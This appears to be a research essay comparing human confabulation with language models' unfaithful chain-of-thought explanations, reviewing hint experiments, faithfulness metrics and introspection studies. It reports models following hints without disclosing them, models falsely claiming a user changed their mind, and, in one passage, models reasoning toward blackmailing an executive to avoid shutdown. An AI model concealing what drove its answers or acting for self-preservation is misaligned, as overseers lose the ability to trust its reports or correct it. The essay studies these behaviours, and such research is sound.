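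By the first measure, more than 20% of the flagged chains counted as faithful in many settings, and as many as 60% in one. By the second measure, at least half counted as faithful in one small Llama model, for every task and type of hint. In two larger models, up to 72% of flagged chains counted as faithful by the first measure when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking an option, but almost none did in most tests where the hint was in the prompt's metadata.

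Zaman and Srivastava also separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain from the part that doesn't. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with a hint. Let *c* and *c*ₕ be the chains that the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

- direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

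The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original chain. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the chain it produced, which amounts to copying a whole chain into a prompt without the hint.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three smaller models on every task, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. The same model may therefore rationalize an answer when a hint gives it outright, and reason its way to an answer when the hint is subtler.

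These tests show that a chain mattered, but they don't show that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The forgetting test applies only when the model gives the same answer without a chain, so passing it doesn't show that the model needed to write its reasoning down. The automatic judge that did the initial sorting was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it missed more than two-thirds of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's wording, and their conclusions held.

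Barez and colleagues allow a faithful chain to omit some internal computations, but it must mention every critical cause. A hint that changes the answer is critical, so the chain about the Hohokam and their temple mounds would be unfaithful by this standard even if every sentence in it helped the model reach its answer. The dispute is largely over what to call such a chain, but under any label it does not fit simple confabulation, because it helps to produce the answer.

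### A third account, or motivated reasoning without a plan

Macar and colleagues found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains of thought written with a hint. The earlier post reports signs that hints interfere with a model's correction of doubtful statements, though this interference is not enough to explain the whole effect. If a model accepts weak arguments when they favour the hinted answer, it resembles Ditto and Lopez's participants, who were slower to accept bad medical news than good.

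However, the 30% figure covers the whole chain. A model that has just seen an expert's answer may doubt itself less in general, whichever answer its reasoning favours. To show a double standard, researchers would need to find that corrections were rarer after statements favouring the hinted answer than after statements against it. Shen and colleagues had expected unhinted chains to show more reversals, in which the model temporarily became less committed to its eventual answer. Their measure of reversals distinguished hinted from unhinted chains no better than chance, although it was based on forced answers, not on words like "Wait".

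By the post's own reasoning, nudging is close to motivated reasoning. For a hint to make a supporting sentence more likely, the model must use some information about which answer that sentence supports before writing it. An internal state that represents the hinted answer and repeatedly makes sentences supporting it more likely would meet the definition of a represented goal. This process would also resemble the selective memory search that Kunda described.

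But a hint could have the same effect through association. Mentioning the Hohokam may just make the model more likely to produce facts about them, as "ocean-moon" made people more likely to name Tide. Inserting a strong argument against the hinted answer halfway through the chain could help distinguish the two explanations. A model aiming for the hinted answer should then favour it more heavily in later steps, while a fixed bias from association should stay about the same size. The copying experiments didn't test this.

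Macar and colleagues note that hints usually fail to change a model's answer, which they take as support for genuine reasoning. This is only weak evidence against a goal, because motivated people also give up on conclusions they can't justify. The résumé study is better evidence, because a candidate's name does not state a conclusion, so the bias could arise from associations without any target answer. But a steady bias toward the user's answer would not have been enough for Claude to work out that it needed a cosine of 0.8. Models probably both work toward target answers and reason with a bias at each step.

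A reader also can't establish a model's motive just by finding one stated in its chain of thought. Macar and colleagues studied chains in which four models faced being shut down and decided to blackmail the executive responsible. Some chains contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences, and any later ones with the same meaning, had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The experiment changed only the written text, so it can't rule out an unwritten goal of self-preservation.

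## Whether confabulation is itself motivated

If people confabulate only to satisfy some desire, then calling a model's explanation a confabulation doesn't rule out a motive. Some philosophers argue that everyday confabulation has a motive, but they disagree about what it is.

### The wish to have had a reason

Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know and be able to give their reasons for what they believe or prefer. If a man expects rain, he can meet this obligation by saying "the forecaster said so." Saying "I tend to trust authority figures" wouldn't meet it, even if true, because that gives only a cause. The shoppers had no reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, so they couldn't meet the obligation honestly and came up with reasons such as the sheerness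 of the fabric.

Keeling thinks this explains three things that other theories struggle with. The first is that confabulators tend to give reasons and not mere causes. In a 2012 survey on ethics, experimenters reversed some of the participants' answers. Two people who had agreed that harming the innocent can be permissible then argued that innocents should never be hurt. Neither suggested a cause such as having been taught this by their parents.

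People also confabulate in private. In studies from 1989, psychologists told participants that nobody would read the reasons they wrote down, and the participants still made them up. This is hard to explain as a wish to avoid the embarrassment of saying "I don't know."

The third is that people seem readier to invent reasons for their own attitudes than for other people's. Nobody has tested this directly, as Keeling acknowledges, but a 2002 study provides related evidence. Pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told one person in each pair that they had scored above average and the other below. Those told they had scored above average tended to think the test was better than those told they had scored below. When participants learned that people often judge tests in this self-protective way, they were more willing to believe it of their partner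 than of themselves. This difference would be surprising if people explained themselves and others by the same kind of guesswork, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed.

Keeling borrows the mechanism from the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory of self-deception, in which a desire makes favourable evidence more vivid and easier to recall. For example, a shopper gives weight to the fact that sheerness is a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but overlooks that all four pairs look the same and that she can't remember thinking about sheerness when she chose.

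That oversight could also happen without any desire, because sheerness may just come to mind faster than the absence of a memory. Keeling says that the desire could be "as minimal as a tendency", which makes it hard to distinguish from a habit of giving reasons.

### Arguments for an audience

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, argues that confabulators are mainly trying to justify themselves, and that explaining what caused their attitude is secondary. One example is a 61-year-old man with a damaged memory who had been married for over 30 years but said it had been about four months. When asked how he could then have four grown-up children, he said they were adopted. He was defending his belief against an objection, since the adoption can't have been his account of how he came to believe he was newly married. Ou's edited models did something similar when they falsely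 said that the user had changed their mind.

Another example comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people a story about a brother and sister who have sex, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people said this was wrong and mentioned the dangers of inbreeding. When reminded of the contraception, they suggested emotional harm, which the story also ruled out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Bergamaschi Ganapini points out that if they had been reporting what caused their judgment, they would have had no need to change their explanation when a reason turned out to be bad, because a bad reason can still be the real one.

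This argument is weaker than it looks. If someone still condemns the siblings after the risk of inbreeding is removed, they have learned that the risk wasn't what sustained their judgment, so even a sincere search for the cause would move on to another explanation. The man with the adopted children is a better example, though his brain damage makes him less typical.

Bergamaschi Ganapini's explanation relies on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others, and only secondarily to find the truth. Listeners have to guard against false information, so speakers benefit from having arguments for what they say. People therefore look for support for what they already think, and are not very critical of what they find. On this theory, people confabulate in private because they are preparing for possible challenges.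 That is plausible, but it means private confabulation can't be evidence against the theory.

Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that the motive is a drive built into the biological function of reasoning, which helps people gain a reputation for being reliable. Unlike Keeling, she denies that it is a desire or an intention, so a shopper could confabulate because of this drive without wanting to impress anyone. The drive is a product of evolutionary pressure, which is closer to training pressure than to a felt desire.

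### Explaining and justifying

Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes confabulation, which is primarily an attempt to explain oneself, from rationalisation, which is primarily an attempt to justify oneself. Bergamaschi Ganapini's examples combine the two. Jefferson uses "rationalisation" more narrowly than usual.

In Jefferson's example, a woman passes a beggar in icy rain and gives him nothing, then sees her friend stop and give him money. She tells herself that he would only have spent her money on drugs. If she also admits that she kept walking because she was cold and her wallet was hard to reach, she is justifying her behaviour without misreporting its cause. If she says she kept walking because of the drugs, she is both rationalising and confabulating. Jefferson thinks the second version is more common, because few people like to admit that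 they did the right thing by accident.

Someone who is only confabulating needs an explanation that makes sense of their behaviour, and in principle it doesn't have to be flattering. In practice it often is, because an explanation that makes sense usually has to make the person look reasonable. People rarely accept "I felt like it" as an explanation, even though it may be true.

### Patients who remember a better life

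Some of the best evidence that motives shape what people confabulate comes from patients with damaged memories. *False selves and fading selves* describes one patient who recalled his hospital stays as holidays at exclusive resorts. To check whether such cases were typical, Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008) had confabulating patients recall stories. The patients' recall was positively biased when they had learned the story as being about themselves, but not otherwise. The bias did not correlate significantly with the mood they reported.

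That pattern is hard to explain as a general preference for happy memories, since that should have affected the other stories too. *Confabulation*, a thesis on similar patients, reports that neither their amnesia nor their problems with planning and control accounted for the bias. Fotopoulou and colleagues suggest that these patients have lost some control over which memories they retrieve, so their wishes have more influence than usual. In their view, the damage causes the confabulation, and the wishes help determine its content.

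Other researchers think that motives matter less. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that patients who confabulate still give the normal answer, "I don't know", to questions such as what they did on 13 March 1985. If they confabulated to hide gaps in their memory, they should do so here too. Some of their confabulations are also dark or unpleasant. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* distinguishes passing confabulations from those that patients act on, for example by trying to leave for a job they no longer have. A desire to fill gaps seems to account for some of the passing ones. Researchers found no link between that desire and the ones patients act on, though wishes might still influence what those patients believe.

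### Inferring a reason from an action

The simplest alternative to these motives is that people don't know the cause and are in the habit of explaining things. The psychologist Max Coltheart attributes confabulation to a general "drive for causal understanding", which people apply to their own behaviour as they do to everything else. Even this account involves some motivation, because Coltheart thinks the relief of finding an answer outweighs doubts about whether it is plausible.

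Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, goes further and argues that inventing reasons is useful. Someone acting rationally starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. Someone rationalizing starts with what they did and works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible. Cushman compares this to Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating beliefs in light of evidence:

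P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) / P(action).

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that snakes bite. She would recoil from a snake 90% of the time if snakes bite, and 10% of the time if they are harmless. She sees a snake and recoils. If she treats this reaction as evidence, she should raise her estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The idea that snakes shoot crossbows would explain her reaction equally well, but it had almost no chance of being true beforehand, so it remains very unlikely.

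She actually recoiled by instinct, not because of a belief about snakes. Her explanation is false, but she has learned something true, because people evolved the instinct for a good reason. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. The same process can mislead people when their action contained no useful information. A shopper who picked the right-most pair of stockings could infer that its knit must be better without wanting to reach that conclusion.

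Critics dispute how useful rationalizations are. Altay and Mercier (2020) reply that the data don't show that rationalizing improves people's reasoning or decisions. They argue that its function is to manage people's reputations. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman lacks good grounds for saying that rationalizations are mostly right on average.

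However, this debate is about why people evolved to rationalize, and a process can have both a useful function and a motive. Hunger, for example, motivates people to eat, and it evolved because the body needs food. Cushman accepts that people find it unpleasant when their actions and beliefs conflict, and that this discomfort motivates them to rationalize, so Cushman's account is less opposed to Keeling's than it first appears.

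### A motive to explain and a motive to conclude

Much of this disagreement disappears once a motive to give some explanation is separated from a motive to reach a particular conclusion. Keeling's desire, Coltheart's drive and a shopper's wish to seem sensible are all motives of the first kind, since none of them favours one pair of stockings over another. The manager who hoped to hire someone from his old school, however, wanted a particular conclusion. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* makes a similar distinction between two benefits that patients get from false memories. Having an answer makes them feel competent, and a flattering answer also gives them a better view of themselves.

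Keeling can therefore disagree with Nisbett and Wilson about whether the shoppers had a motive without disagreeing about whether they were biased toward the fourth pair. Confabulation still differs from motivated reasoning, provided that "motivated" refers to the conclusion and not to the act of explaining.

On Keeling's account, the shopper does favour the conclusion that she had a reason for her choice. She is still impartial about the stockings, so the same remark can be confabulation about the stockings and motivated reasoning about herself. On Bergamaschi Ganapini's account, people are motivated to defend whatever they already think. This motive biases their arguments toward a conclusion only once they hold it.

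So a model's general tendency to justify its answers isn't enough to explain why it reached a particular answer, though it could explain why the model's arguments became one-sided after it settled on that answer.

### Felt desire

The case of the model that silently switched to the professor's answer, Hohokam, helps test which kind of motive a model could have. If the motive was a felt desire, the model would have experienced something like a wish to please the professor or unease about disagreeing.

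One way to look for such feelings is to ask models about them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were consistent. Models gave low scores to tedious tasks, such as counting to a billion, and high scores to many programming tasks. When they chose between two tasks in a separate conversation, the one they consistently chose had scored 12 points higher than the other on average.

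Nahum and colleagues also changed the wording of the tasks. Offering a $1,000 reward made models more likely to choose a task, and calling a task futile made them avoid it. Discouraging messages reduced the quality of their work, but encouraging ones did not reliably improve it.

These results show that the ratings help predict what the models will do. They are much weaker evidence of feeling, and Nahum and colleagues don't claim that the models have subjective experience. Models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. The human participants had expected people, but not AI systems, to be keen on this task. The models may have learned from human writing which tasks sound appealing, and a model that has learned how discouraged people behave might also put in less effort after a discouraging message.

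Philosophers who reject talk of minds in language models, often called deflationists, have a good argument against relying on models' reports of their feelings. Models learn from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so they would produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticize many deflationist arguments in *Deflating Deflationism*, but accept that this one is plausible for reports of conscious experience. (This is Geoff Keeling, not Sophie Keeling, who wrote about confabulation.) If the model had said that it felt anxious about contradicting a professor, the report would have told us very little. We therefore have no good evidence that a felt desire produced the answer, though this doesn't prove that models feel nothing.

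### Represented goals and played roles

The requirement that the model represent a goal is easier to meet. The model would need an internal state that represented "Hohokam" as the answer to reach and made supporting sentences more likely. Claude's backwards calculation of a cosine shows that a model can have something like this. But Chua and Evans looked only at the text of the Hohokam answer, so they couldn't tell whether such a state produced it.

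If confabulation does serve a goal, that goal might belong to the model or to the character it plays. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung compare several ways of understanding models as playing roles. On the view that Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023, a chatbot is like an actor with no goals of its own. The audience can say that Hamlet wants revenge without thinking that the actor does. Similarly, the deferential assistant wants to agree with the professor, and the model only produces the assistant's lines. On a more recent view, models learn to simulate many characters from human writing, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. If so, we should expect to find internal representations of the character's beliefs and desires.

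Some evidence suggests that a model's apparent preferences belong to the character it is playing. Berger and Dung describe a probe that seemed to track how much a model liked a task. When the model played its usual assistant, the probe's signal was strong for maths and weak for writing phishing emails. When it played an evil character, the signal became strong for phishing.

But a goal that belongs to a character can still be a represented goal. If a state inside the model represents the professor's answer and steers the reasoning toward it, the resulting argument will be biased whether the state belongs to the model or to the assistant it is playing. Whose goal it is matters more for predicting how the model will behave in other contexts. A researcher could ask the same question while the model plays a student who enjoys contradicting professors. If the bias toward "Hohokam" disappeared,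 the goal probably belonged to the assistant. If the bias persisted whatever character the model played, that would be more reason to attribute the goal to the model itself.

Berger and Dung point out that this distinction may not hold if a model never drops a character. Some philosophers think that having a desire is largely a matter of behaving as though one has it, and on that view a model that always plays a character would have the character's desires. Others would want to find a difference inside the model between playing a role and having a desire.

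Deflationists who see models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns from their training text, would object that calling any of this a goal is a misleading way to describe next-word prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations may be compatible. Explaining a person's action in terms of brain cells doesn't show that the person had no desires, and predicting the next word can involve reasoning if the prediction requires it. They add that "it predicts the next word" fits any output equally well, so it gives little help in anticipating which answer a model will give.

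This reply works against a general dismissal of goals, but it doesn't show that the model had a goal in this case. Deflationists can argue that the model merely associated the hint with facts about the Hohokam, which is a simpler, competing explanation. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by suppressing whatever represents the professor's answer as the one to reach, while leaving the model's general knowledge of the Hohokam intact. If the chain of thought then stopped favouring the Hohokam, a goal would be the better explanation.

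### Training pressure

Training pressure is the easiest sense of "motivated" to satisfy. It could explain why the model didn't mention the professor if the model's real training rewarded silence about such influences, as Chua and Evans's substitute grader did. Nobody outside the company knows whether the real training did this.

People may be under a similar pressure. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that other people reward us for explaining our behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and that we learn to give our best guess because we can't directly observe what caused the behaviour. Cushman thinks this leaves out something important, because people who rationalize a choice often change what they want, as well as what they say they want. But Bem's account of how a speaker could acquire a habit of giving reasons without aiming at any conclusion fits a trained model well.

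Calling this pressure a motive makes the term too broad. If graders preferred confident explanations, training pressure would have shaped both Claude's claim to have carried the 1 and the silence about the professor. A represented goal could be present in one case and absent in the other, so defining a motive as a represented goal is more useful for telling motivated reasoning from confabulation in a model.

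## Whether models have access to the causes of their answers

Confabulation also requires that the speaker lack access to the real cause. If a model can tell that the professor's opinion changed its answer but still gives the temple mounds as its reason, lack of access doesn't explain the false explanation.

This inference has limits. Access to one internal state doesn't guarantee access to another, so the evidence has to concern whatever caused the answer. Even if the model could have reported that cause, omitting it doesn't establish a motive, because a habit from training could also keep it out of the explanation. Lack of access doesn't rule out a motive either, because a model without access to the cause of its answer may still be arguing toward a target conclusion.

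Lack of access probably doesn't explain some omissions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of twelve reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the final answer didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. In the 55.4%, the model had written about the hint's influence before it gave its final answer. But reading one's own text isn't introspection, and the model wasn't necessarily hiding anything, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. It is harder to find out whether models can report causes they haven't written down.

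### Planting a concept in a model's activity

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) solved this problem by creating the state. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activity during another task makes the model represent bread even when the text doesn't mention it.

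Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a planted concept, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one. In one successful case, Lindsey planted a pattern derived from text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

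A model with "bread" planted in its activity will tend to start talking about bread, and could then work out what happened by reading its own words, as any outsider could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the thought before naming the concept. Planting a concept might also just make the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often than usual.

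The result is still fragile. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognized the planted concept. Even successful replies may contain invented details. The model described one planted thought as "overly intense", but the experiment confirms only that it detected a thought and roughly what the thought was about.

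### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to choice blindness. Users can write part of a model's reply through its programming interface. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

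Lindsey then repeated the test, but planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often and sometimes claimed to have intended it. Planting the pattern afterwards, while the model was reading the question, did not have a similar effect.

The conversation was identical with and without the planted concept, so rereading it can't explain the difference. The model must have drawn on something left over from its earlier activity. Wu's test, which told models they had made the opposite choice, couldn't show this because a model could catch the error by rereading what it had written.

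People in the photograph experiments often defended a choice they hadn't made, even though nobody had tampered with their memories. Opus 4.1, by contrast, usually rejected the false word until Lindsey altered the trace of what it had been about to say. Its behavior is more like that of people in the brain-recording study, whose reports followed the signal from their original decision when that signal was strong.

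Once the model accepted the word, however, it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one reply, it recognized that this explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. The model had some access to whether it had been about to say "bread", but not to the real cause, which was Lindsey's intervention. It invented a reason instead, much as P.S. did with the chicken shed.

The ability may be narrow. Lindsey suggests the model checks whether a word fits what it had been predicting, which would help it resist users who insert words into its responses. This effect was strongest in one part of the model, while a different part mattered most for detecting planted thoughts, so the two tests probably rely on separate mechanisms.

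### Detecting a change and guessing what it was

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on where they planted the concept, Qwen detected it in 4% to 54% of the trials that produced a usable reply, but named it correctly in only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported a thought when none had been planted.

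"Apple" was the most common wrong guess at the planted concept for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete words, whereas partial access to the planted concept should have produced guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't tell what.

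Three further results support this. Putting the concept's name into the model's earlier reply raised correct identification by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen, but raised detection by at most 11. When the researchers added the pattern only until Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected the change about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when they had planted it in later layers. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones: Qwen typically gave the wrong guess "apple" about 12 words into its reply, while a correct answer could take over 40. The continuing push toward the planted concept seems to have produced many of the correct answers without the model recognizing the concept.

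Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The pattern resembles Maier's cord experiment, where people knew that an idea had come to them and credited the useless hint. But the hint was a plausible cause of their idea, whereas nothing in the experiment with Qwen made apples likely. Qwen chose "apple" 97% of the time when just asked to name a word. It seems to have fallen back on this default because it had no theory about what a researcher would plant. A model explaining an exam answer can choose from many plausible reasons, so its guesses would be much harder to recognize as guesses.

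Some of the detections also reflected false confidence. At many of the layers where concepts were planted, Qwen was as willing to say that a different model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it was less willing to say this about another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported its own planted thoughts more often than it made any of these other claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that part of the effect is real.

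Models can sometimes report where a change was made as well as that something changed. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed three smaller models ten labelled words, planted a concept at one of them, and asked which position the researchers had altered. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but the models averaged 44% to 66%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tested each model on the concepts it had done best on in earlier trials. They also found that one small group of components influenced whether the model reported a change and another influenced which position it named.

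### How training affects what models report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated where this ability comes from. The researchers tested Google's Gemma3-27B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not a concept had been planted, so its reports gave no indication of whether one was present. After post-training, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of planted concepts at one of the strengths tested.

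To find out which part of post-training mattered, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published copies from each stage. The ability to detect planted concepts appeared after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The previous stage, in which the model learned to imitate good replies, did not produce it. When the researchers repeated the preference training with the preferences shuffled, the model could barely distinguish planted concepts from blank trials. Training on any one subject area produced some ability, even though none of this training was about detecting planted concepts.

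Post-training also seems to limit this ability. Many assistants learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. When Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's internal activity associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for planted concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They traced part of the detection mechanism to features that promote the answer "No" by default. A planted concept activates other features that suppress this default, and the model reports a thought if the suppression is strong enough.

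A model can deny detecting something even when a signal of it is present. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had planted one. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, although the model's middle layers contained a strong signal that faded before the output. Adding a document about how a model might detect such changes raised the probability to 39.9%, with false alarms still below 1%.

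This worked much less well in other cases. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, and planting a concept also changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Even so, a model's failure to report a cause is weak evidence that it lacks access to it, because training may have made the model less likely to report what it detects without giving it a goal of concealment.

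### When an outsider would do as well

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used a strict version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders to test 21 open models. The outsiders for each model were the other models, some nearly identical to it.

They used pairs of sentences that differed only slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. A model's actual preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences:

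actual preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

Its stated preference comes from its answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. If model A can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own actual preferences better than they match those of a very similar model B:

*r*(stated A, actual A) > *r*(stated A, actual B).

The models generally answered the grammar questions well, but after accounting for how similar two models were, Song and colleagues found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities. Its answers predicted those probabilities about as well as they predicted the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. This is good evidence against a general ability of models to access their own internal states, although reporting word probabilities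 may be harder than reporting a reason.

In earlier work, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the models didn't need to introspect to do this. For some of the labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. For others, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label once Singh and colleagues broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text.

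Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can recognize planted thoughts specifically. In ordinary trials, something unusual happens only when researchers alter the model's internal activity, so a correct report could mean that the model detected the alteration itself or only that something was unusual. The researchers added trials in which they planted nothing but told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as planted thoughts. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

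Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general rather than introspecting. They think real introspection requires an internal state that represents another state, as when a program stores a description of its variables in addition to using them. Zou and colleagues instead count detecting an anomaly as a form of introspective access if the anomaly is an internal change and the model's report depends on it in the right way.

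The weaker standard is enough to establish the kind of access that matters for confabulation, because a model that bases its report of a change on the change itself isn't guessing from general knowledge. But a mechanism that detects unusual activity would probably not help a model explain why it chose Hohokam, because prompts often include someone's opinion, and following it may not produce activity that looks unusual.

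### Preferences learned from examples

Explaining a choice usually means saying what counted in its favour. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this more directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher total:

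score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅,

where *a* is the value of an attribute and *w* is its weight. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense was no guide. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then used the models' new choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for copies that hadn't learned the preferences, so the trained models weren't relying on general knowledge. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no choices appeared in the same conversation.

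Training the models on correct reports for half the characters improved their reports for the other half, which then correlated with the actual weights at 0.74 and 0.75. This is close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The training also improved the models' reports about new characters whose preferences they had never been taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

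Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Teaching a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, which it could then do without examining how it chooses. Even if the models were introspecting, they were reporting general preferences. A model could know that it values high ceilings without noticing that a professor's remark had changed its latest answer. The human studies have the same gap between knowing a general preference and knowing what caused a particular answer.

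Some evidence suggests that models' explanations of individual answers also contain inside knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do next, across all the model families tested. Song and colleagues failed to find this advantage over outsiders for grammar. However, an explanation can help predict behaviour in general and still leave out the hint that decided a particular answer.

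### Noticing a state and knowing why one answered

The planted-concept experiments show that some models can sometimes notice an internal state. To know why it answered as it did, a model would also have to know that the state changed its answer from what it would otherwise have been. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for this kind of access using a hint much like the professor's. Exam questions began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert for at most 1.8% of questions, and the fourth did so for 6.4%.

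Eftekharizadeh points out that this omission could happen in two ways. The process that writes the explanation may never use the information about the hint, or it may use that information without mentioning it. Only the first possibility fits simple confabulation, and the text looks the same in both cases.

Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models. In the case with the most promising evidence of access, one pattern of internal activity reliably showed which option the expert had named, and altering it changed what the model was likely to write in its explanation. However, most of that change seems to have come simply from disturbing the model, because a pattern found in the same way from scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, had 61% to 76% as large an effect. The fourth model passed one of the tests, but that test compared alterations of different sizes.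 Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not established", which leaves open that the models have it.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability in eleven leading models, including GPT-5.5. Each model answered a question containing a user's suggestion, then stated what its answer had relied on. The researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave that answer at most once without it. They scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of uninfluential ones it correctly left out, so that guessing would score 0.50.

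The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the user in at most 31% of the cases where the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of these cases, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so it was mostly crediting users indiscriminately. A model may therefore report an influence without having detected one.

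Zhou and colleagues trained four open models using the models' own answers with and without the extra information, which raised their scores substantially, to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not improve its final statement, which stayed at 0.50 while its chain of thought scored 0.74, a gap similar to the one Young found.

This doesn't show that the trained models have access to the causes of their answers. They may have learned to judge which questions they would have got right without the suggestion, and to infer its influence from that. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a model with 397 billion parameters learned to mention hints about as accurately as a version of Claude Opus that had only read the transcript. By Nisbett and Wilson's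 standard, this isn't evidence of access, because an outside observer did about as well.

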